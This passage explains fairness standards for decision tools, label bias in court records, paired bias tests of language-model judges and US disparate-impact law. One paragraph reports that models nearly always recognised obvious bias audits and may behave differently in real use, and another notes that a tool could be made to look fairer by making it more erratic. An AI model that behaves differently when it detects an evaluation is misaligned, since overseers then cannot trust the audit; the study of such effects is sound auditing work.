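- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is fairly simple. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If people without the outcome have an average score of x and people with it have an average of y, then

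(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

The result holds for any method of scoring, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

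*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that no two of equal success rates, equal error rates and calibration are compatible. For example, a tool with equal error rates upholds a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of each group's claims, where p is the share of the group's claims that are good, FNR is the share of good claims rejected and FPR is the share of bad claims upheld. When p differs between groups, their success rates can be equal only if the tool upholds good and bad claims equally often, which would make it useless.

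These theorems don't say how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer that question for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the imbalance between groups and the miscalibration within them, using suitable weights, and find that

total = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

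A more accurate score therefore leaves less total unfairness across the standards, whereas an adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only replace one kind of unfairness with another. But the total is a net figure, so a bias in one direction can hide a bias in the other. Elzayn and Goldin also cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that in practice tools can often come close to meeting several standards at once if people tolerate small violations.

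The conflict can be avoided under other assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how a developer can sometimes keep a score calibrated while equalising the error rates of the decisions based on it. It also describes how equal error rates and predictive parity can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. The second approach helps little in a deposit dispute, where the tenant has already moved out and the facts are fixed.

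### When the record is prejudiced

Error rates, calibration and predictive parity all depend on the label Y, which in adjudication is usually somebody's past decision. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

The deposit example shows how badly this can mislead an auditor. The previous section compared a model that matches every past decision with one that upholds every deserving claim. The table gives each model's results for group A and then group B. The first four rows treat the record as correct, and the last uses each claim's actual merits, which a real auditor would not know.

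| | Matches the record | Upholds every deserving claim |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50%, 35% | 50%, 50% |
| False positive rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 23% |
| False negative rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 100%, 100% | 100%, 70% |
| Deserving claims refused | 0, 150 | 0, 0 |

The prejudiced model has equal error rates and predictive parity because it predicts the record perfectly. The fair model fails both standards because it upholds 150 claims from B that adjudicators wrongly refused, and the audit counts these as errors. Only the success rates correctly show which model is fairer.

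The prejudice can also stay hidden when the tool is imperfect. Suppose that the tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 cannot tell B's 150 wrongly refused claims from the 350 that adjudicators upheld. It recommends upholding 70% of each, or 105 and 245. The 105 are the only claims from B that the record would count as false positives, and all of them deserved to succeed. Judged on the merits, the tool therefore upholds no undeserving claims from B, but it upholds 150 from A, or 30% of that group's undeserving claims. An auditor who trusted the record would still find predictive parity and equal false negative rates.

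In the example, both groups have a true base rate of 50%. With correct labels, the formula would give both groups a false positive rate of 30% at the same PPV and FNR, so all the standards could be met together. At least part of the apparent mathematical conflict can therefore result from earlier prejudice.

It is hard to say how much of the COMPAS dispute has this origin. Chouldechova cites figures showing that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many new offences never led to an arrest. In ProPublica's data, the base rates would be equal if, among defendants with no new arrest, about 20% of the white defendants and none of the Black defendants had reoffended without being caught. That is an extreme assumption, but in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied their assumptions about unrecorded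 offences in two criminal-justice datasets and found that even a small bias in the labels could call an audit's conclusions into question.

### The case against parity measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination even when the labels are correct. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. Out of 100 people with a true risk of 40%, 60 will not reoffend, and all 60 count as false positives. A group with more people at 40% will tend to have a higher false positive rate, even though the court applied the same rule to everyone and estimated every risk correctly. The error rate depends partly on people far from the cut-off, but discrimination usually concerns where the decision-maker sets it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

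Equalising false positive rates can lead a court to detain lower-risk defendants and release higher-risk ones. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to replace the single 25% cut-off with cut-offs of 17% and 31%. They assign the lower cut-off to Black defendants, but their argument works only if it applies to white defendants. The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

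A developer could also equalise the false positive rates by making the tool less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by discarding information about Black defendants. The rates became equal only when the tool was barely better than guessing for that group, ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%.

Calibration alone is not a sufficient safeguard. For example, a bank could score applicants only by postcode and ignore their incomes. If people of different races default equally often within each postcode, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse reliable borrowers in poorer areas.

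They instead propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex where this improves the estimate, and applying one cut-off to everyone. In a bail decision, the cut-off would be the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50%.

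Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a later version of the paper, proving that, under fairly natural assumptions about what decision-makers want, common fairness rules almost always lead to a policy that everyone would consider worse than some available alternative. They mention a 2019 Idaho bill, never passed, that would have imposed one such rule by requiring bail tools to have equal error rates.

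Perhaps the most useful reply is law professor Deborah Hellman's. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a good reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the tool makes worse, though it does not prove unfairness. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. On this view, ProPublica's figures justified an investigation but did not prove that COMPAS was unfair.

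Others question whether calibration deserves its special status. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not usually see a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and finds no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

A single cut-off also depends on correct risk estimates. With the deposit forecasts learned from the prejudiced record, a cut-off of 0.75 for everyone would refuse every deserving claim from B, even though those forecasts are calibrated against that record. Corbett-Davies and Goel would not defend this result, since they describe label bias as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Their argument against parity measures is strong where an auditor can trust the labels, but much weaker for records of discretionary decisions.

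### A sentencing score and a money claim

The right standard depends on how the tool's output affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a medical score that a doctor interprets, it recommends calibration. A sentencing score resembles both cases, because a professional interprets it and a high score can lead to a longer prison term.

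A sentencing score should at least be calibrated by race and by sex, because a judge can't use it sensibly if its meaning varies with the defendant's group. The label should be an arrest for a violent offence instead of any arrest, because Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report. The auditor should then compare false positive rates at whatever score triggers a harsher sentence and use Chouldechova's formula to calculate how much of any gap follows from the recorded base rates. The developer should have to explain the rest.

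The part that follows from base rates still hurts people. If defendants rated higher risk get the longest permitted sentence and the others get the shortest, Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend,

difference in average sentence = (longest − shortest) × difference in false positive rates

If 12 months depended on the score, the gap of 21 percentage points in ProPublica's data would mean an extra 2.6 months for Black defendants. Setting a different cut-off for each race would reduce this difference but would treat people differently by race. A court could instead let only 3 months depend on the score, which would reduce the difference to about 0.6 months.

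In a money claim between two parties, the tool has to decide whether the landlord owed this tenant the deposit, not predict what tenants like this one tend to do. Deciding like cases alike should therefore come first. Equal error rates should come second, for both wrongly upheld and wrongly refused claims, because the first error costs the landlord as much as the second costs the tenant. Calibration matters mainly if the parties see a forecast and may settle based on it. Unequal success rates are a reason to look for a cause, but they aren't a defect in themselves.

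To measure those error rates against more than past decisions, the auditor should have independent adjudicators decide a random sample of old claims again, without information that reveals the parties' groups. In the deposit example, 100 refused claims from each group would be enough to expose the problem, because adjudicators who judged the merits correctly would uphold about 23 of the claims from B and none from A.

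## Testing a tool by changing who the parties are

A paired test submits the same case to a tool twice, changing only a party's identity, and compares the two decisions. The tester doesn't need to know who deserved to win, so prejudice in past decisions can't distort the result the way it distorts error rates. The test also doesn't require access to the tool's weights or training data, so it is practical for commercial models.

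### Designing the test

For the deposit claims, a checker could proceed as follows:

1. Decide in advance which comparison will count as the main result.
2. Draw a random sample of real claims of the kind the tool will decide, including borderline ones.
3. Leave out cases in which the law makes the trait relevant. A test for disability bias, for example, should exclude claims about a landlord's failure to adapt a flat.
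4. Write two versions of each file that differ only in the tenant's group, and correct every pronoun and exhibit so that the file doesn't contradict itself.
5. Submit each version in a separate session, with the instructions and settings that the tool uses in practice.
6. Submit each version several times, and record every answer, including refusals.

The checker also has to choose how to reveal the trait. A medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), gives models the same patient under eight identities, which combine four races with two sexes. One condition states race and sex, and another only implies them through the patient's name. Stating the trait is unambiguous but can look odd in a legal file, while a name looks natural but the model may not associate it with the group. Using both methods helps a checker interpret a result of "no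 difference" from either.

Varying the strength of the case also helps, because bias is unlikely to affect a tool's answer when that answer is obvious. For example, *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) varies relevant facts in a realistic Czech divorce case and checks models' recommendations on shared parenting for gender bias.

### Telling bias from inconsistency

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, so some pairs of cases will get different decisions by chance.

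Suppose a checker runs 1,000 pairs of deposit claims and the tool makes the same decision on both versions in 940. In 40 pairs, it upholds the claim when the tenant is from A and refuses it when the tenant is from B. In the other 20, it does the reverse. If b is the number of pairs that turn against B and a is the number that turn against A, then

z = (b − a) / √(b + a) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6

If the tool ignored the tenant's group, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Statisticians usually treat a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than 5% of the time.

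The size of the bias is measured separately from z. Here the tool upholds 2 percentage points fewer claims when the tenant is from B, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. If 150 pairs had turned against each group, z would be zero and there would be no sign of bias, but the tool would still be seriously unreliable because a tenant's result would often depend on luck.

Repeated runs make a small bias easier to see. If a tool upholds a tenant's claim in 8 runs out of 10 when the tenant is from A and in 6 out of 10 when the tenant is from B, the difference for that case is 0.2. The checker averages these differences over all the cases and divides the average by its standard error, which depends on the number of cases, not the number of runs. Running one file 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of the difference for that file only.

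The same arithmetic can compare two versions of a model. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real customer disputes at a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. When the testers replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, 11 decisions changed, ten towards the company and one towards the consumer (z = 2.7). The newer version applied the burden of proof to customers more strictly. That may be a defensible reading of the rules, but it raised the company's win rate from 86% to 95%.

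### JudiFair: Chinese criminal sentences

For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, one of the largest paired tests on court cases, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's savings and whether the court broadcast the trial online. (They call these characteristics "labels", which here does not mean recorded outcomes.) The characteristics have 161 possible values in total, and JudiFair has one version of every judgment for each value, which makes 177,100 files.

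The researchers excluded cases in which the characteristic they varied was legally relevant. When they varied the defendant's occupation, for example, they left out bribery and other crimes by officials. They told each model to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, and submitted every version separately. They tested 16 models, 15 of them at a temperature of 0.

For each characteristic, they then fitted a regression:

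ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × (1 if the file has the changed value, 0 if not) + βᵢ + ε

The term βᵢ is a separate constant for each judgment i, so the regression compares only versions of the same case. The coefficient α is the effect of the change, and ε is the variation the regression doesn't explain. Because the regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, an α of 0.10 means a sentence about 10.5% longer.

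With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% threshold for significance, chance alone should produce about 10 significant results. The models had between 12 and 39, and for 14 of the 15 models the number was too high to plausibly be due to chance. Most of the significant effects were between 1% and 14% of the sentence, and 10% of a five-year sentence is six months.

The table converts some of the published coefficients into percentage changes in the sentence.

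| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | No savings instead of a million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% | −5% |
| GLM 4 | −3% | +2% | −5% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6% | −9% | −11% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8% | −13% | −12% |
| LFM 7B | not significant | +4% | +8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts and that models generally treated female defendants more leniently. Their detailed results for sex don't support this. Of the nine models listed with a significant effect of sex, six gave women longer sentences. Minority defendants got shorter sentences than Han defendants in most of the models where ethnicity mattered. The direction of these effects varies so much between models that a single prejudice inherited from Chinese judgments can't fully explain them.

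Some of the effects may have a cause other than prejudice. The court's level was among the characteristics that most often changed the result, and higher courts usually gave longer sentences. In China those courts handle the more serious cases, so a model may have used the court's level as a sign of how serious the crime was. This is still a mistake when the facts are identical, but it is a different problem from punishing someone for their ethnicity.

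The researchers also checked whether models' errors were larger for some groups than for others. A model can have unequal errors without being biased against either group, and it can be biased even when its errors are equal. For example, if men and women both received 150 months and a model gave men 100 and women 200, it would be biased against women, but its error would be 50 months for both. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly unequal errors.

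The most discussed finding is probably that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones had more significant biases. One would expect this if models became more accurate by learning the habits of real judges, including their prejudices. But even the better models were far from accurate, and the average error across all 15 models was 65 months.

The correlation between error and number of biases also depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error (111 months) and the fewest significant biases (12). Excluding it weakens the correlation from −0.70 to −0.42, calculated from the published figures, which is no longer statistically significant with only 14 models.

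LFM 40B was also the least consistent model. Its sentence changed in 59% of the comparisons, compared with about 17% for the median model. Random variation makes a real effect harder to detect, so a model may show few significant biases only because it is erratic. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the answers became less consistent and fewer biases also reached significance. A developer could therefore make a tool look fairer in this kind of test by making it more random.

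The models tested with JudiFair date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most are small, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current tools. Within that year, newer models were no less biased than older ones.

### Sympathetic parties and human judges

A paired test is more informative when human judges have decided the same cases. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran repeated two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges.

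*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal against a war-crimes conviction that 31 judges had decided in an earlier study by Spamann and Klöhn. Some case files described the defendant as a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others described him as a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither description was relevant to the legal question, which was whether the defendant's help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. The files also differed in whether an earlier decision supported the conviction.

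The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent 25 times, showed no significant difference. When precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Someone who reads only a decision-maker's explanations can miss a large effect, which is a strong reason to use paired tests on both people and software.

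However, the experiment used only one case, and GPT-4o's 100 decisions on it measure one model's random variation. The two descriptions differed in both ethnicity and conduct, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced the judges. GPT-4o decided much as 91 law students had, and Posner and Saran doubt that students judge better than professionals, so they don't conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge.

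The result was less clear with newer models. Posner and Saran gave the full case file to four of them, running each at two temperatures. Sympathy had a significant effect in four of the eight runs, and in one of those, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sympathetic defendant did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent of the four, showed no effect at either temperature.

They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because the full file was too long for it and they gave it summaries instead. But they summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. By their own account, the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The explanation may instead be a difference between the models themselves.

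The wording of the task also mattered. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Anyone testing a tool should therefore use its exact instructions, including any to disregard a party's race or sex.

In a later experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. The question was which state's law applied. They varied which party was more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a firm rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, so sympathy can't have changed any of its decisions. The judges reached the correct result significantly less often.

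This is good evidence that a recent model can ignore an irrelevant appeal to sympathy when the law gives a clear answer. It is weaker evidence about decisions such as sentence length, where the law allows a range of answers and a small bias wouldn't count as an error. Neither experiment isolated the effect of race or sex.

### Victims, prestige and simulated jurors

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025 for two biases that psychologists have found in people. One is the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been a victim. The other is the halo effect, in which prestige in one respect affects unrelated judgments. Liu compared the models' results with those of earlier human studies.

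| Change to the case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke the person's iPad (rating of the person's character, 9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Employer is a prestigious company (compensation for discrimination) | 3.0 times as much | 1.6 to 3.0 times as much |
| Embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist (sentence) | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| Expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

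The models were at least as favourable to victims as people were, and mostly less influenced by prestige. Liu also found that, unlike people, the models did not judge a sexual-assault victim less favourably for having at first consented to intimacy. But only two models answered both versions of that question, and both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time. Scores at the top of the scale can hide a difference between the versions, so this result is weak evidence.

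These figures are rough. Each comparison used one invented case and ten valid answers per version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the company ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Liu left out refusals, which were more common in the version where the victim had never consented. Refusing one group's cases more often is itself unequal treatment, so a checker should count refusals as results. A higher award against a prestigious company isn't necessarily biased, since its employees may have lost higher salaries.

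Lawyers have also begun to use models as mock jurors. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 recent models play jurors with a range of political views in 500 invented US criminal cases. The models made 432,000 decisions, which Wu scored from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crime). Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of decisions were the same with or without a statement from the defendant. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict slightly harsher, by up to 0.59 points.

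Wu then measured how well each juror matched each defendant by multiplying two scores. The juror's score was for ideology, from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and the defendant's score showed, on the same scale, which side would sympathise more. A better match made the statement more helpful in most of the models, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effects of emotion and remorse were smaller and less consistent. Jurors with conservative profiles also gave harsher verdicts than those with liberal ones.

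These results don't show that the models would favour anyone if asked to decide neutrally, because Wu's instructions told them whom to imitate. The two defendants in each of Wu's cases also made different statements, so they aren't strict pairs. In practice, if a developer gives an adjudication tool a role such as "an experienced commercial arbitrator", the model may adopt attitudes it associates with that role.

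### A model trained on US court records

Paired tests also work on models that predict court events from structured data. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes one trained on US court records. Its developers changed one feature at a time, such as age or race. Changing race moved the predicted probabilities by an average of only 0.0009, or about a tenth of a percentage point, but the model predicted a finding of probable cause more often for Black defendants.

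A tiny average effect can hide a larger effect on one kind of decision, so a checker should report each outcome separately. The number of earlier cases influenced the model's predictions more than race did, though that number may itself be a proxy for race.

### How a paired test can go wrong

Some edits produce files that no court would see. Some JudiFair files, for example, state the judge's sexual orientation or savings, which real Chinese judgments don't. Stating that the judge had no savings shortened LFM 7B's sentences by about 40%, which probably reflects how the model handles a strange statement more than how it would treat a real case. JudiFair also instructed models to follow the inserted statement where it conflicted with the rest of the file. A checker should ask a lawyer to read a sample of the edited files and remove any that look artificial.

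Names can suggest social class, age or religion as well as race. If one group's names are more common in poor families, a difference in decisions might be due to class rather than race. Using many names for each group, matched as closely as possible on class, reduces this risk. If the whole difference comes from two or three names, race is a less likely explanation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. But the models nearly always recognised an audit when its purpose was obvious. Testing real files one at a time, mixed in with ordinary work, makes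 a model less likely to recognise the test.

The format of the question can matter as much as the parties' identities. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models two otherwise identical applications side by side, the models called every comparison a tie, whether the applications differed in race or in a hobby. In other side-by-side comparisons, being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect they measured. Their tests didn't involve courts, but a tool that compares a tenant's statement with a landlord's could also favor the one listed first. A checker can test for this by swapping the order of the statements.

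Cases are hardest to test when the trait is part of the facts. A harassment claim may depend on remarks about the claimant's religion, and a self-defence case on the difference in size between a woman and her attacker. Changing the trait in such cases creates a different case. Even in a deposit dispute, if the checker changes only the name, other clues in the file may still point to the original group.

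*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes an alternative to editing the file. The tester leaves race and sex unstated and alters the numbers that represent them inside the model while the model reads the file. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use this method on most commercial tools. It is also hard to be sure that the altered numbers represent only race or sex.

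### What a null result shows

Suppose that of the 1,000 deposit pairs, 30 turned against each group. The estimated bias is zero, but the margin of error is

1.96 × √60 / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The test has therefore ruled out a large bias in these claims, but not a small one. In 100,000 claims from B, a bias of 1.5 points would mean 1,500 extra refusals. With only 100 pairs and the same rate of changes, the margin would be nearly 5 points. A developer who reports "no significant bias" should also have to report this margin.

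A checker can find out whether the test detects bias by planting a known one, for instance by altering a copy of the tool so that it refuses an extra 3% of B's claims. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of different sizes in their audit, and the measured differences tracked them. This makes their null results more convincing, because it shows that the method could have found a bias of that kind.

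Even a precise null result applies only to the trait that the checker changed. It doesn't rule out bias through proxies such as the tenant's district, which stay the same in both versions. The test also wouldn't reveal a general bias in favour of landlords or companies, since the tenant is still a tenant in both files. In the cryptocurrency disputes that Wolters Kluwer describes, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Both models could have produced those results while treating consumers of every race identically. To find a general bias, a checker needs to compare the tool's decisions with independent decisions on the same claims, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

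## Running the disparate-impact test from US employment and credit law

Paired tests can miss bias that works through a proxy, such as a tenant's district. The disparate-impact test can detect it because it compares the success rates of real groups. Whoever runs the practice must then justify any large gap. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Treating people differently because of such a trait is disparate treatment, which is harder to prove against software because software has no motives.

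The US federal government stopped most of its enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine in 2025 and 2026, but the test is still part of the main employment statute, and private claimants can still use it.

### Where the test comes from

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements held back Black applicants and employees more than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. *Constitutionality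 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the case and argues for narrowing the doctrine.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court limited what statistics alone can prove. At an Alaskan salmon company, most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. An appeal court had accepted this contrast as enough initial evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that employers would turn to racial quotas if raw statistics could make them liable. It required workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

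The Court also made it easier for employers to defend a practice. They had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Act wrote the test into Title VII in three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
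2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate aim with a smaller disparity.

Credit law had a similar test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age and receipt of public assistance. From 1977, the federal rules under the Act, known as Regulation B, referred to an "effects test" taken from *Griggs*. Under the official commentary, reproduced in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, a neutral lending practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met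 a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The bank in an earlier example, which scored applicants only by postcode and ignored their incomes, would probably have failed this test, because adding incomes would let it predict defaults better and turn away fewer reliable borrowers from poorer areas.

### Step one: measuring the gap

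Suppose that an agency decides deposit claims with the tool that reproduces its past decisions. The tool upholds 500 of 1,000 claims from A and 350 of 1,000 from B. Employment law doesn't govern deposit claims, but the arithmetic is the same:

35% / 50% = 0.70

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. To reach 80%, B would need 400 upheld claims, 50 more than it has.

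A significance test asks a different question: could chance alone have produced the gap? If p is the share of all claims upheld (here 850 of 2,000, or 0.425) and n is the number of claims from each group, then

z = (0.50 − 0.35) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/n) = 0.15 / 0.0221 ≈ 6.8

US courts have often looked for a z-score of at least 2 or 3, so this gap is far too large to attribute to chance. The two measures give the same result here, but they can differ when the sample is small or very large.

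| Claims from each group | Upheld, A | Upheld, B | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

If 50% of group A's claims and 35% of group B's succeed, the ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. But with only 20 claims from each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, and one more success for B would raise the ratio to 0.80, which passes. At the same success rates, the gap becomes statistically significant at about 84 claims per group.

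With 100,000 claims from each group, the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though chance can't explain the gap. The difference of one percentage point means that B has 1,000 fewer upheld claims than it would at A's rate. Under the 1978 guidelines, a difference smaller than the four-fifths threshold can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

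The ratio also depends on which outcome the checker counts. If a fraud screen clears 95% of benefit claims from A and 85% from B, the ratio is 0.89 and the screen passes, even though it flags claimants from B three times as often. By contrast, success rates of 2% and 1.5% fail the rule although they differ by only half a percentage point. A checker should report the rates and the number of people affected as well as the ratio and z.

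None of this identifies the cause of the gap. After *Wards Cove*, a claimant has to connect the gap to a specific practice, which is difficult when a tool only advises. Suppose the tool recommended upholding 480 claims from A and 460 from B, and officials then changed some of the results, bringing the totals to 500 and 350. The tool would account for only 2 of the 15 percentage points. An agency can make this comparison possible by recording each recommendation separately from the final decision. Under an exception in the 1991 Act, a court may treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This could help a claimant challenging the use of a language model that processes a whole file at once.

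A claimant also needs to know which group each person belongs to. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race except on mortgage applications, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### Step two: what makes a tool necessary?

The agency would probably defend its tool as accurate, since it agrees with the record in 100% of cases and few hiring tests predict job performance nearly that well. But the agency's legitimate aim is to uphold valid claims, not to match the record. Having independent adjudicators re-decide a sample of refused claims, as suggested earlier, would show that the tool serves this aim badly for group B.

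Employers have the same problem when they check a hiring model against supervisors' ratings. If supervisors marked one group down unfairly, a model can predict the ratings well without predicting who does good work. A model's accuracy supports a necessity defence only if the label it predicts measures what the practice is supposed to achieve.

How much the defendant must prove is now in dispute. *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026), a reply from the advocacy group National Women's Law Center, says adequate proof could be, for example, evidence that the practice predicts who will perform well. The 1978 guidelines call for a formal validation study. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), such a study has 19 to 34 "essential" documentation criteria,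 depending on its type.

The Office of Legal Counsel would require far less. It thinks an employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. The deposit agency would almost certainly pass this version of the test because the tool saves staff time, but it could well fail the stricter version.

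### Step three: finding a less discriminatory model

An employer might have two or three exams to choose from, but a developer can train hundreds of models cheaply. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The difference may come from which inputs the developer includes, how complex the formula is or which random weights the training starts from.

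Suppose that the agency has a choice of two imperfect tools, both tested against the same 2,000 past decisions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the record | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Claims upheld, group A | 500 | 450 |
| Claims upheld, group B | 350 | 400 |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Both models are 85% accurate and uphold 850 claims in total, so landlords as a whole lose equally often under either. Model 1 wrongly refuses 75 claims and wrongly upholds 75 in each group. Model 2 wrongly refuses 100 claims from A and 50 from B, and wrongly upholds 50 from A and 100 from B. If the agency insisted on Model 1, a claimant could offer Model 2 as a less discriminatory alternative. However, 25 more of the claims from A that adjudicators had upheld would then fail.

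This strategy fails against a tool that matches every past decision. If accuracy is measured against those decisions, no alternative can equal the tool's accuracy, not even a model that upholds every deserving claim. A claimant therefore has to contest the use of past decisions as the label before comparing models.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for finding alternatives to a lender's model. The lender sets performance requirements, such as limits on false-positive and false-negative rates. The method then looks for the linear model, such as a logistic regression, that meets those requirements with the smallest gap between groups. It either returns a better model or proves that none exists. Tests on consumer-finance data showed that ordinary training can produce disparities that aren't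 needed to meet the lender's requirements.

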